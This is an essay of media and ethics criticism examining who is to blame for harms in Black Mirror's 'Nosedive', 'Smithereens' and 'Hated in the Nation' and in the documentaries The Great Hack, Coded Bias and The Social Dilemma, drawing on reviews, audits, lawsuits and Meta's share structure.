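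Brooker has said the main difference from "Nosedive" is that in China a central government does the assessing, which he finds more sinister. This overstates how centralised the Chinese system is, but he is right that officials run much of it. Someone on a court's blacklist can say which court put them there and what they must do to get off it. Lacie knows that a guard took one point from her rating, but she can't name anyone who could restore the rest of her 4.2.

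### How far Lacie is to blame

Michael Schur and Rashida Jones, who had worked together on the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, wrote the script for "Nosedive" from Brooker's outline. In Brooker's early version, the main character, Lacie, was out to game the ratings system, but Jones and Schur turned her into someone who needs to please people. Jones was thinking of an idea she credits to Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, that women learn to be liked and men learn to be powerful. Slate's *Black Mirror’s Stars and Writers on How They Made the Most Disturbing* (2016) concludes that the villain is a culture that measures Lacie's worth by how well she pleases others.

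The makers mostly avoid blaming the technology. Brooker told Slate that "technology doesn't tend to be the villain in most of the stories". The director, Joe Wright, said in Den of Geek's *Speculative Fiction* that judging ourselves against other people "is deep within us and isn't about technology", although he thought social media might magnify it. That may be true of the anxiety, but Lacie is kept off a plane only because someone has also turned other people's opinions into a number and set a cut-off.

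Schur described the setting as "a parallel present" in TIME's *Rashida Jones and Mike Schur's Black Mirror Episode Will Make You Rethink*. He didn't think social media turned anybody evil, but he thought people found it easier to be cruel online because they didn't have to see the effect of what they said. The episode doesn't fit this explanation, because many of the people who mark Lacie down are standing in front of her, and the airline agent gives her a huge smile after doing it. They can be cruel to her face because her low score makes it safe to offend her.

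In the same interview, Jones said she was struck that in Lacie's world "There's no opting out." Susan comes close to opting out, but only after losing her husband and her standing. Jones attributed more of the problem to users when she told Refinery29, "We're addicted to Likes."

Some critics thought the satire encouraged viewers to look down on people who care about online approval. Jamie Loftus, writing for Inverse, called the episode an extended cautionary tale about relying too much on that approval. She complained that the series makes "finger-waggers" feel self-righteous and that the episode overlooks what social media offers creative people. Brooker doesn't accept the label because, as he told Leader (2016) in *Charlie Brooker*, a cautionary tale has to supply a solution and he never knows what the solution is.

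Reactor's reviewer blamed Lacie more directly, finding her open longing for approval less attractive than swearing or stealing. VICE's reviewer thought her neediness was as unattractive as it would be in real life but "much easier to understand", because approval is the currency of her world.

VICE has the better argument about why Lacie wants a higher score, though she brings some of the trouble on herself. Ryan, a 3.7, has already found somewhere to live, so Lacie wouldn't be homeless without Pelican Cove. She also pays the deposit before she has the score, although the consultant has told her she could reach 4.5 in 18 months. Her impatience explains why so much depends on getting to the wedding, but it doesn't explain why an accident with a drink should help keep her off a plane. Susan's husband also wanted a higher score, and another tenth of a star might have got him treated.

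## Founders who have lost control in two Black Mirror episodes

In two *Black Mirror* episodes written by Charlie Brooker and directed by James Hawes, the people officially in charge of a technology can't stop what they started. In "Smithereens" (2019), the founder of a social media company complains that his platform has become far more addictive than he intended. In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), a manufacturer loses control of its robot bees, which start killing people. "Nosedive," by contrast, never shows anyone who runs its ratings.

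A person has lost control of a system when they are officially responsible for it but can no longer decide what it does or switch it off. The episodes show three forms of this loss, and each would need a different remedy.

| Form | What happens | In the episodes | What would restore control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled founder | Staff, investors and targets determine what the product does, while the founder keeps the title | Billy Bauer, by his own account | Different targets, and a leader with the authority to set them |
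| Seizure | Someone with no authority over the system takes it over | Garrett Scholes hijacks the bees | Locking him out |
| Secret government access | The state uses the system for a purpose it hides from the public | The bees recognise faces | Removing the access |

Failing to foresee results, as Facebook did with "meaningful social interactions", is different from losing control. Bauer, the founder in "Smithereens", treats the two as one problem.

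### A kidnapping to get a phone call

Chris Gillhaney (Andrew Scott) drives for a ride-hailing app in London in 2018. He waits for passengers outside the offices of Smithereen, a company much like Twitter, until an employee, Jaden (Damson Idris), gets in. Chris drives him out of the city and pulls a gun, then loses his temper when he learns that Jaden is an intern who has just started. A police officer spots Jaden in the back seat with a bag over his head. During the chase, Chris swerves to avoid two teenage cyclists, and the car stalls in a field.

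Chris's only demand is to speak to Bauer (Topher Grace), the company's chief executive. He sends Jaden's manager a photo of Jaden at gunpoint, and the message reaches Penelope Wu, the chief operating officer in the United States. Bauer is on a ten-day silent retreat, and his staff are very reluctant to disturb him. Refinery29 (2019) calls him the company's "true boss" and notes that he doesn't appear until the 44th minute, nearly two-thirds of the way through the episode.

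While Chris waits, Smithereen's staff go through his social media profiles and find out more about him than the police do. He used to be a teacher, his fiancée Tamsin died in a car crash three years earlier, and he has been planning a kidnapping for weeks. They also record what he says while he is on hold. Culture Whisper called this a "worrying transfer of power to the corporation". Victoria Turk of *Wired* thought it unrealistic, because such companies usually avoid getting involved in police work.

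Chris threatens to shoot Jaden in five minutes. Wu and the FBI tell Bauer not to call, but he calls anyway. According to TV Insider's *‘Black Mirror’ Holds Viewers Hostage in ‘Smithereens’*, Bauer uses company talking points until Chris shouts at him to speak like a human being.

Chris then explains why he wanted the call. He was driving when Tamsin died, and he had looked down at a notification from Smithereen just as the cars collided. The other driver was drunk, so people blamed him and not Chris.

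Bauer replies that Smithereen wasn't supposed to be like this. Kleinman's review, *'Black Mirror' Season 5, Episode 2 “Smithereens” Says What Zuckerberg Won't*, quotes the speech at length. Bauer says that the company had to keep optimizing and engaging people until the app was like a crack pipe, or a Las Vegas casino where "we sealed off all the fucking doors". The company has a department that does nothing but adjust the product. "They've got dopamine targets, and there's nothing I can do to stop it," he says, calling himself a "bullshit frontman". He adds that he is about to leave.

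Chris hints that he will now kill himself, and Bauer begs Chris to let him help. Chris asks for one favour, for Hayley, a woman from his therapy group. She has been trying to guess the password to her dead daughter's account on Persona, another social network, to find out why her daughter killed herself. Chris wants Bauer to get Persona to give her the password.

Chris then tries to let Jaden go, but Jaden stays and grabs for the gun to stop him from killing himself. Police snipers fire into the car while the two men struggle. People around the world glance at their phones and carry on with their day. Brooker said that the most important day of Chris's life is "reduced to the level of a pop-up".

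### Does Bauer have an excuse?

Bauer says that "we" sealed the doors but "they" have the targets, so he stops including himself at about the point where somebody chose what to increase. A real company couldn't set dopamine targets, because an app can't measure dopamine. Its managers pick targets from what the app can record.

Bauer has a good deal of power during the crisis. He overrules his chief operating officer and ignores the FBI. Chris has just heard Bauer call himself a figurehead, but still assumes that Bauer can get a rival company to release a dead woman's password, and Bauer doesn't say that he can't.

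These powers don't prove that Bauer could have made Smithereen less addictive. A phone call barely affects the company's income, whereas a less absorbing app would show fewer advertisements, so investors and staff might resist it much more. But he never mentions anyone refusing his orders. Resigning would also take him out of the job from which he could most easily order a change.

Bauer admits that he started the company, but he blames only other people for what it does now. Chris has far better grounds for blaming someone else, since the other driver was drunk and the company designed its notifications to get his attention. Yet he holds himself responsible for looking at the phone. Scott told Thomas Gorton of *Dazed* that after a mistake like this "you can blame it on yourself" or on the powers that be, "but both of those things exist".

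The makers were more sympathetic to Bauer than this. Brooker told Gorton that Bauer was "struggling to be at the helm of this thing he's created", which had turned into something he "didn't quite see coming". By that account, Bauer failed to foresee the damage but would be free to change course once he saw it. Annabel Jones, who produces the series with Brooker, went further and said that Bauer is as lost as Chris and feels out of control.

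Brooker based the retreat on a real one. In 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, tweeted that he had been on a silent retreat, and users filled the replies with complaints that Nazis were running around on the site. Brooker saw a parallel with Chris, who uses a meditation app and is also struggling to control his mind. Dorsey and Chris are alike in their state of mind, but their situations differ, because Dorsey's users were complaining to someone they thought could do something about the Nazis.

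In *Charlie Brooker interview*, published in *The Independent*, Shepherd (2019) asked whether the series was a warning. Brooker said no, because "technological progress is completely inevitable" and he and Jones think more about the characters. His answer sounds rather like Bauer. Jones was more specific in the same interview, citing the number on a phone's home screen that counts unread emails. She said designers add such things "subtly and incrementally", and nobody tells users about the changes. A series of small design changes can easily feel inevitable to users, but it should feel less so to the head of the company that makes them.

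### What chief executives can order

Bauer's claim would be hard for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder, to make. He is chairman and chief executive of its parent company, Meta, which has two kinds of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares on April 1, 2026. Counting both classes, he held about 13.5% of the shares:

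341.8 million Class B + 0.6 million Class A = 342.5 million of 2,538.4 million shares

He had 60.8% of the votes:

(341.8 million × 10 + 0.6 million) / (342.4 million × 10 + 2,196.0 million) = 60.8%

BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder listed, had 2.8%. Zuckerberg would win even if every other shareholder voted against him, including in votes on who sits on the board that could dismiss him.

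Some investors have tried to change this. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* proposes giving every share one vote and phasing out the extra votes over seven years. Meta's board opposed a proposal on the same subject in 2026, arguing that the existing structure lets the company focus on the long term. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at that year's meeting. Zuckerberg can use his extra votes against any proposal to remove them, so no such proposal can pass unless he agrees.

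Shareholders can't force a chief executive with voting control to keep a target he wants to drop, but that control doesn't help him know what thousands of employees are doing or predict how users will react. Bauer may be in a weaker position, because an unhappy board can fire a founder who lacks voting control. "Smithereens" doesn't explain who owns the company, so viewers have only his word that he is powerless.

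Elon Musk is the best-documented case of a chief executive who changed a feed by order. He owned and ran Twitter, though he didn't found it. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, he and President Joe Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got about 29 million views, while Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it.

Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, reported that Musk's cousin James then asked Twitter's engineers, at 2:36 on Monday morning, for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". It reported that about 80 of them worked on it and that, later that day, the software was multiplying the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000.

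A factor that large makes the rest of the formula almost irrelevant. A tweet that scored only 0.001 before the multiplication would outrank the cousin's holiday photo from the invented example, whatever weight a reshare had.

Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). But Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, reported that researchers at Queensland University of Technology had collected Twitter data that appeared to support the report. HuffPost put the rise in traffic to his tweets at nearly 740%. Some of that increase could have come from people who looked at his account because of the dispute, so the traffic is weaker evidence than the documents.

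Musk's order was much easier to carry out than the one Bauer would have needed to give. It required one number, and the people it hurt were those whose posts appeared lower down. Making an app less compulsive, by contrast, means people use it less, as Facebook found with its "bad for the world" model. They also spend some of the time they save on competing apps, as users did in the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds.

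A founder with Zuckerberg's voting power could therefore have shut Bauer's department or given it different targets, though the company would have lost revenue. Bauer's "nothing I can do" is fair only in the sense that he couldn't have made people like Chris stop looking at their phones altogether.

### What critics made of Bauer

Most of the sympathetic reviews praise Bauer for saying what real executives don't. Kleinman called him "the tech CEO we need" and credited him with at least recognising that he has lost control, unlike executives who insist that only they can fix the damage. TV Insider described him as a man trying to get back in touch with himself instead of a "cold Mark Zuckerberg-type", and TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’: How Topher Grace Traveled Into the Past for ‘Smithereens’* also described him as rather pitiful.

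In Science & Film's *People as Commodity*, the psychologist Rosanna Guadagno accepted the distinction Bauer draws between himself and the rest of his company. She thought he had a heart and a conscience but was surrounded by "mercenary people" who cared only about profit. Yet she also hoped that after talking to Chris he might rebuild the platform around good relationships between people, which would require the power he says he lacks.

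Grace, who plays Bauer, had expected a more villainous character when he read the script. He later told an interviewer that he wasn't sure Bauer was "as trapped as he says", and that he didn't like people of this kind. Chris Longridge, of Digital Spy, read Bauer as a god who seems to know everything, looks like Jesus in a Renaissance painting, and "turns out to be just a guy". On that reading, the disappointment is deliberate. Chris Gillhaney goes to extraordinary lengths to reach the one person who could answer for the app, but Bauer apologises without taking responsibility for it.

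Den of Geek's *Black Mirror season 5* called the episode "a moralising thriller", and many reviewers thought its message about phones was too simple. Rice Media's writer found it the most plausible episode of the season, partly because everything in it seemed so normal that at first it was hard to blame technology.

Bauer can be sincere and evasive at once. His distress on the phone seems real, and he breaks his retreat to save a stranger against his colleagues' advice. But his account leaves out his own authority, and viewers who sympathize with him are more likely to miss that. He resembles the repentant insiders of technology documentaries, but he is still in charge when he repents.

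### The bees and the hashtag

"Hated in the Nation" is mostly a flashback from a public inquiry where Detective Chief Inspector Karin Parke (Kelly Macdonald) is giving evidence. Bees have become extinct, and the government has released Autonomous Drone Insects, robots made by a company called Granular, to pollinate plants in their place.

Jo Powers, a journalist facing heavy online abuse over her latest article, dies with her throat cut. Her husband says she did it herself with a wine bottle. The autopsy reveals a robot bee lodged in the part of her brain that registers pain, so she probably hurt herself to make the agony stop. The next day, a rapper called Tusk, who has insulted a child fan on television, dies when the magnet in a hospital scanner pulls a bee out through his eye.

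Parke and her trainee Blue Coulson (Faye Marsay) discover that both victims were targets of the hashtag #DeathTo. Automated accounts have been posting a video that explains the "Game of Consequences", in which the person whose name appears most often with the hashtag each day will die. The leader is now Clara Meades, who was photographed being disrespectful at a war memorial. The detectives take her to a safe house, but Rasmus Sjoberg, who is monitoring the bees for Granular, loses control of all of them. The bees swarm around the building, and one gets in through an extractor fan and kills her.

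The detectives learn only afterwards how the bees find people. Coulson works out that the bees recognise faces, and Sjoberg admits that the government paid for them on condition that it could use them for mass surveillance.

The culprit is Garrett Scholes, who worked on the bees at Granular. His flatmate and colleague, Tess Wallander, had attempted suicide after a post of hers attracted mass hatred, and he had saved her life. The police find his manifesto in the memory of the bee that killed Powers, trace him from the location data in a selfie, and raid his hideout. He has gone but left behind a hard drive that appears to offer a way to shut the bees down.

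The drive is a trap. It also holds a list of the phones of everyone who has used the hashtag, and Parke realises that these people were his real targets. She tries to stop Shaun Li, of the National Crime Agency, from deactivating the bees, but he overrules her. The shutdown seems to work for a moment, and then the bees kill all 387,036 people on the list.

Scholes's game chooses its victims by counting posts, not with a recommender system. Unlike a feed, it makes one choice for everybody. The count is a crude proxy objective because it measures how many people used the hashtag #DeathTo, not how many wanted someone dead. A primary school teacher who uses it against Powers thinks it is a harmless joke. Nick Shelton, a detective, posts it with Scholes's name, hoping to provoke him. Both posts count as votes, and Shelton dies with the others who used the hashtag.

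On a real platform, a ranking formula would also have affected the vote. It would have shown some people's offences to many more users than other people's, and a post wishing death on a stranger would probably have drawn plenty of replies. The episode leaves this out, so the crowd alone seems to choose the victim.

### Dividing the responsibility

| Party | What it did | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
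| Scholes | Hijacked the bees, invented the game, and planned the killing of the voters | Everything |
| Granular | Built bees that one of its staff could take over, with facial recognition inside | The surveillance, but not the hijacking |
| The state | Demanded the surveillance and kept it secret; Li triggered the final attack | The surveillance; Li also had Parke's warning |
| The crowd | Named people for death | At first very little; later, that the deaths were real |

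Scholes deserves most of the blame. Without him, the bees would not have killed anyone, no matter what people posted. He is a villain in the full sense because he intended both the early murders and the last attack.

The state bears the next largest share of the blame. Scholes found his victims using facial recognition, which the bees had because of the state's secret access. Robots built only to pollinate flowers would not have needed it. The secrecy also meant that the detectives chose a safe house for Meades without knowing what the bees could do. Granular accepted the state's condition, and Sjoberg told the police about the access too late to help Meades. Li made a smaller mistake. He was trying to save lives with a shutdown that looked as if it would work, although Parke had told him that Scholes probably wanted it.

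The crowd is the hardest to judge. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that if a group of bystanders all let a swimmer drown, each is to blame, because each had a duty to attempt a rescue. Feinberg's bystanders can see the swimmer, but the teacher couldn't see that anyone would die, so her fault was cruelty towards a stranger, which is bad but isn't complicity in murder. People who kept voting after the news had explained the game, when the Chancellor, Tom Pickering, was in the lead, are much closer to Feinberg's bystanders. Any one of their votes was unlikely to decide the result, but the game couldn't work without votes. Scholes punishes both groups in the same way, killing about 129,000 voters for each of the three people who die by the vote.

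Wallander's story is much closer to what happens on real social media. The abuse nearly killed her without any bees, hacking or government surveillance, and probably without any one person intending it. Her story has only a small part in the thriller because a detective plot needs a suspect.

Brooker had been in a similar position. In 2004 he joked in *The Guardian* about the assassination of George W. Bush and received a stream of violent messages, an experience he compared to having an "ominous ion cloud hanging over you". He also drew on *So You've Been Publicly Shamed*, Jon Ronson's 2015 book about people who suffered mass humiliation online. Emily VanDerWerff of *Vox* thought that Scholes, who has grand ideas and forces people to consider the dark side of technology, might be a version of Brooker. Brooker said he modelled Scholes on two terrorists, Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik.

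When an interviewer asked whether policing Twitter would help, Brooker said, "I don't know the answer!" He thought people should be more accountable for what they post, but found it hard to see how that could happen without the law. In the episode, Scholes escapes the law, but Coulson, whose colleagues believe she has killed herself, tracks him down abroad and texts Parke. The original ending included a shot of Coulson putting a knife in her bag.

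## Whom three documentaries blame

Charlie Brooker could decide what Garrett Scholes knew and intended, but documentary makers have to work this out from testimony and records, and the people they accuse can answer back. *The Great Hack* (2019), *Coded Bias* (2020) and *The Social Dilemma* (2020) all argue that companies and institutions have harmed people with data and automated decisions, but they differ widely on who or what is to blame.

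### Cause, fault and liability

Someone causes a harm if it would not have happened, or would have been less serious, without what they did. They are morally at fault if they knew or should have known about the danger and could reasonably have acted differently. They are liable if a court can order them to pay for the harm or to change their conduct.

A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury without being at fault, while a drunk driver who gets home safely is at fault even though nobody was hurt. If a courier carelessly runs someone over on a delivery, his employer usually has to pay, even if the employer trained him well.

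Software can cause harm but can't be at fault, because it can't know or care about a danger. A film that traces a harm to software therefore leaves open which people, if any, did wrong.

| | *The Great Hack* | *Coded Bias* | *The Social Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named wrongdoer | Cambridge Analytica and its chief executive; Facebook to a lesser extent | Police forces, a landlord, a school district, and companies that sell the software | No individual; the advertising business model, and three fictional men |
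| Mechanism | Political ads aimed at people according to their personalities | Software that makes more errors about some groups, or that nobody can check | Feeds and notifications built to increase engagement |
| Victims | Voters, and people whose data the firm took | Mostly women, Black people and poor people | Users and society, represented by a fictional family |
| Who speaks | A professor, a journalist and former employees of the firm | Researchers, campaigners and people the software has affected | Mostly former employees of technology companies |
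| Remedy | Legal rights over personal data | Bans, and laws requiring checks before use | Regulation, a different business model and better habits |

### Cambridge Analytica as the culprit

*The Great Hack*, directed by Karim Amer and Jehane Noujaim, has the clearest villain of the three in Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and closed in 2018. The film follows David Carroll, a New York professor who uses British law to demand the data the firm holds about him. It also follows Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist who helped expose the firm, and Brittany Kaiser, who used to sell its services.

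The firm got some of its data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher who ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan could harvest data on as many as 87 million people, a figure from The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

The evidence that the firm behaved badly is strong. Channel 4 News secretly filmed the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, suggesting ways to entrap politicians. In January 2019 an affiliated company, SCL Elections, pleaded guilty to ignoring the regulator's order to answer Carroll's request properly. A court fined it £15,000, and Carroll never got the rest of his data.

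The evidence that the firm changed an election is much weaker. Kaiser says on camera that it bombarded "persuadable" voters in swing states with material until they saw the world as the firm wanted. This is what she used to tell clients, and the film presents the sales pitch as an accusation without establishing whether the product worked.

The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, examined Cambridge Analytica's computers and files and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the firm had bought large amounts of commercially available data on American voters and analysed it mostly with standard methods and off-the-shelf tools. Its claim to hold 5,000 data points on every voter may have been an exaggeration, and some of its own staff worried about what its leaders were saying in public. Denham also found that the firm's only involvement in Britain's 2016 referendum,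 to which the film connects it, was some early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party. She was investigating how the firm used data and did not measure whether its advertisements changed anyone's vote.

Microtargeting means choosing a political message for each person based on data about them. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found that on one policy issue it was, on average, at least 70% more persuasive than other strategies. Cambridge Analytica promoted itself as having thousands of facts about each person, but the study found no further gain from using more than one.

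A gain of 70% can also be small in absolute terms. If an ordinary advertisement changes the minds of 10 voters in 10,000, a targeted one would change 17. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) drew on 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero.

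Even these results can't rule out the film's suggestion that the firm tipped the election. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by a combined 77,744 votes out of about 13.9 million. If about 39,000 of his voters there, or 0.28% of everyone who voted, had switched to Hillary Clinton, she would have won all three states. Most field experiments could not detect an effect that small. But the same reasoning applies to anything that might have moved a few voters in those states, including the candidates' travel schedules.

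Facebook has a smaller part in the film than its actions justify. The company allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends, and without that rule Kogan's quiz would have yielded data on only 270,000 people. The Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the maximum at the time, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion the next year.

Meta received a much larger penalty in 2026. New Mexico had sued the company over what Facebook told residents about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. On September 25 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its executives misleading, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Ordered To Pay $25 Billion Over Misleading Claims, User Data Scandal*. The jury found more than 43 million violations of state law, based on how many people each statement had reached. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would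 have owed about $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion in October, or roughly $570 per violation. Meta had asked him not to go above $3.45 billion and says it will appeal.

One of Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican "heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them", according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. If he is right, Meta is liable for $25 billion although nobody has proved that the deception harmed anyone. But Mathew found that senior leaders had been involved in deliberate, repeated violations, and that Facebook's internal inquiry after the scandal was ineffective by design, partly because executives had pressed staff to keep its costs down, according to Mint's *43 million ‘willful violations’*. Those findings do not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica could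 control voters.

### Error rates and institutions in Coded Bias

Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* begins with Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, building an art project with face-detection software. The software doesn't register her face until she puts on a white mask. She goes on to test commercial products systematically.

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru described that test in *Gender Shades* (2018). They gave three products 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted how often each product mistook a man for a woman or the reverse. Some months after the companies saw the results, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and published the new figures in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

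| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft's product was wrong about 6.3% of the faces overall, but it was wrong about one in five of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. This could have happened without anyone at the companies intending it, and the film doesn't suggest that anyone did. But the companies could have run the same test before selling the products, and the speed of the improvements suggests that the problem wasn't very hard to fix.

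An audit like this compares the software's answer with a known correct one. Feeds can't be audited this way, because nobody can say which post should have come first for a given user. This is one reason *Coded Bias* can prove its central claim in a few minutes, while *The Social Dilemma* relies on testimony and drama.

Buolamwini's test measured how well software guessed gender, whereas the police use face recognition to match faces in the street to a list of wanted people. Amazon made this objection when its own product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the retest. Its defence looked weak after December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many face-matching programs also made more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

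Kantayya puts most of the responsibility on the institutions that use such software. In London, police officers stop a 14-year-old Black schoolboy after a false match. The program made the error, but senior officers had chosen to use it on people walking past, and the officers on the street chose to stop him. In Brooklyn, a landlord wants to replace tenants' keys with face recognition. The tenants don't want him to track them, and a more accurate system would strengthen that objection.

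Daniel Santos, a teacher in Houston, had won awards for his work when a formula rated him a poor teacher. The company that owned the formula kept it secret. Teachers sued the school district instead of the company, and in 2017 a federal judge let them argue that the district had denied them due process, because they had no way to check their scores. The district settled. The lawsuit, much like Kantayya's film, targeted the party that had chosen to rely on scores it couldn't explain.

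People such as Santos and the Brooklyn tenants speak for themselves in *Coded Bias*, and most of its experts are women who study these systems from outside the companies. Nobody on screen therefore needs forgiveness. The remedies are also specific, since the tenants want their landlord to drop his plan, which he eventually did, and Buolamwini asks Congress to restrict face recognition.

Kantayya nevertheless gives the technology a voice, a synthetic one that plays over computer graphics between scenes. Many of its lines come from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had taught it to post racist and sexist abuse. Software produced Tay's words, whereas screenwriters made up everything the three men in *The Social Dilemma* say. But hearing one voice throughout a film about a landlord's cameras, a school district's scores and a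 police watchlist could lead viewers to imagine that one machine is behind them all. These systems had different makers and owners, and the film is at its best when it names them.

### The builders in The Social Dilemma

Elizabeth Pankova, reviewing *The Social Dilemma* for The New Republic, pointed out that its only villain is fictional. She thought it "a waste of money to hire an actor" to play the algorithm when real creators of algorithms were already on camera. In her view, the film blames a vague "system" and spares the people who built it. It opens with interviewees settling into their chairs and making small talk, which she read as a way of presenting powerful people as ordinary, nervous men.

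Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, made the charge at greater length in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*. He argues that the film is a "redemption tour" for its interviewees because they get credit for inventing something in one scene and say in the next that nobody is to blame for it. He thinks the film treats Mark Zuckerberg gently because the interviewees can't attack him without inviting the same attack on themselves.

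His main argument is that nobody should trust these people to fix the problem, because either they were fools who did not see what could go wrong, or they did see, went ahead anyway, and are lying now.

Loeb's dilemma is too simple. A person can make a reasonable decision that turns out badly, as YouTube's managers may have done when they switched to watch time. Someone else might have learned about a harm after a few years, argued against it and left. The film probably includes people of several kinds, and Sean Parker admits in his archive clip that he knew. But the film seldom establishes what each person decided, when they learned of the damage and what they did next. Viewers need those facts to tell these people apart, so Loeb's complaint is still fair.

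Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, had described the type in her essay *The Prodigal Techbro* in March 2020, six months before Netflix released the film. The title refers to the biblical parable in which a younger son wastes his inheritance, comes home starving and offers to work as a servant. Farrell's technologist comes home without remorse, keeps his money and contacts, and becomes a moral authority. He gets the invitations and funding instead of the campaigners who had raised the same concerns for years for little pay.

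Loeb would rather have heard from people such as Safiya Noble and Meredith Broussard, who both appear in *Coded Bias*. As an example of what went wrong without them, he cites Tristan Harris's claim in *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when bicycles showed up. Many people did, and Loeb thinks a graduate student could have caught the mistake. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* makes the same correction and adds that Tim Kendall, the former Facebook executive who gets the most screen time after Harris, was running a company that helps people limit their phone use. That doesn't make his claims about addiction false, but viewers should have known that he had a product to sell.

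The film-makers have answered part of this on The Social Dilemma website. They write that they wanted people who had contributed to the problem to explain its causes, but that "we can't rely on the people who created the problem" to solve it. Their reason for interviewing insiders is sound. Former employees know what happened in meetings that outsiders never attended, and without Frances Haugen the weights in Facebook's 2018 formula might still be secret. But the statement about solutions doesn't match the film, in which Harris says that "we" built these things and have a responsibility to change them. The film-makers also promised that the accompanying campaign would give activists and survivors a hearing, but far more people watched the film than followed the campaign.

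Irina Raicu disliked the three men as much as Pankova did, but she defended the film's politics. Pankova had complained that the film offers only a nod to regulation and then leaves the problem to its viewers, with advice about turning off notifications. Raicu replied that it is more than a nod when so many people from Silicon Valley argue for regulation. When the interviewer asks Harris who is responsible for dealing with the harm, he says the platforms are. She reads the tips during the credits as ways for people to protect themselves while they wait for regulators to act.

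Raicu is right that the film holds companies responsible for the remedy, but Pankova's main charge concerns the past, and the film does mostly excuse the people who ran those companies. A company can be responsible for repairing a harm without being at fault for it, as when a firm recalls a car because of a defect nobody could have foreseen. Harris says the platforms have a duty to repair the harm, but the film includes much less about who at those platforms did something wrong, and several interviewees deny that anyone did.

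The film is similarly gentle about politics. Loeb suspects the film-makers invented the Extreme Center to avoid saying that a real boy like Ben would probably have ended up on the far right. John Sailer, writing for the conservative think tank American Compass, objected that the film presents polarization and populism as accidental results of bad algorithms. He thinks they express legitimate anger at the power of people with elite credentials, including both those who work at Google and those who leave to campaign against it. In his view, the film flatters both groups by suggesting that voters would have been content if the software had been better.

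Loeb and Sailer disagree about populism, but both notice that a story in which the software went wrong suits the programmers. American polarization was rising long before social media feeds existed, which gives Sailer some support.

### Netflix's own recommender

Netflix, which distributed *The Social Dilemma*, also uses software to recommend what to watch. Techdirt complained that the film never mentions this, although Netflix was among the first internet companies to invest heavily in recommendation and once offered a $1 million prize to anyone who could improve its software. Techdirt first described Netflix as the film's funder, then acknowledged in an update that others disputed this, but maintained that it made little difference because Netflix had promoted and distributed the film so widely. Loeb noted that after the credits Netflix asks viewers for a thumbs up or down and then plays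 something else.

The film-makers reply that the important difference is who pays. Netflix's subscribers pay a flat fee, so the service earns the same from someone who watches for ten hours a day as from someone who watches for one hour a week. They add that people curate the catalogues of many streaming services and that many of these services check facts rigorously.

The reply had some merit in 2020. The public can't post videos on Netflix, so its recommender doesn't reward people for posting provocative ones. But a subscriber who watches one hour a week is more likely to cancel than one who watches every evening, so Netflix has a reason to increase viewing even if it earns nothing directly from the extra hours. In 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said that the company was competing with sleep. The reply became weaker in November 2022, when Netflix began selling a cheaper subscription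 with advertisements, because more viewing on that plan gives it more advertising to sell.

The omission doesn't make the film's claims about Facebook or YouTube less true. But a comparison with a recommender that has a different business model would have helped viewers judge how much of the harm comes from advertising, which the film blames for nearly everything.

### Films that name a company

*Can't Look Away* (2025), a documentary by Matthew O'Neill and Perri Peltz, follows lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, who represent parents whose children died after something happened to them online. A lawsuit needs a defendant, so the film has to be more specific about companies than *The Social Dilemma* is. Snapchat features heavily because some of the children bought pills containing fentanyl from dealers they met there.

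In such a case the dealer is plainly at fault, and his part in the death isn't unintended in the way a feed's effects are. The parents argue that the company is also at fault because its product made it easy for dealers and teenagers to find each other. Both the dealer and the company can be at fault. But the film mostly follows one side's lawyers, whose job is to make the strongest case against the company.

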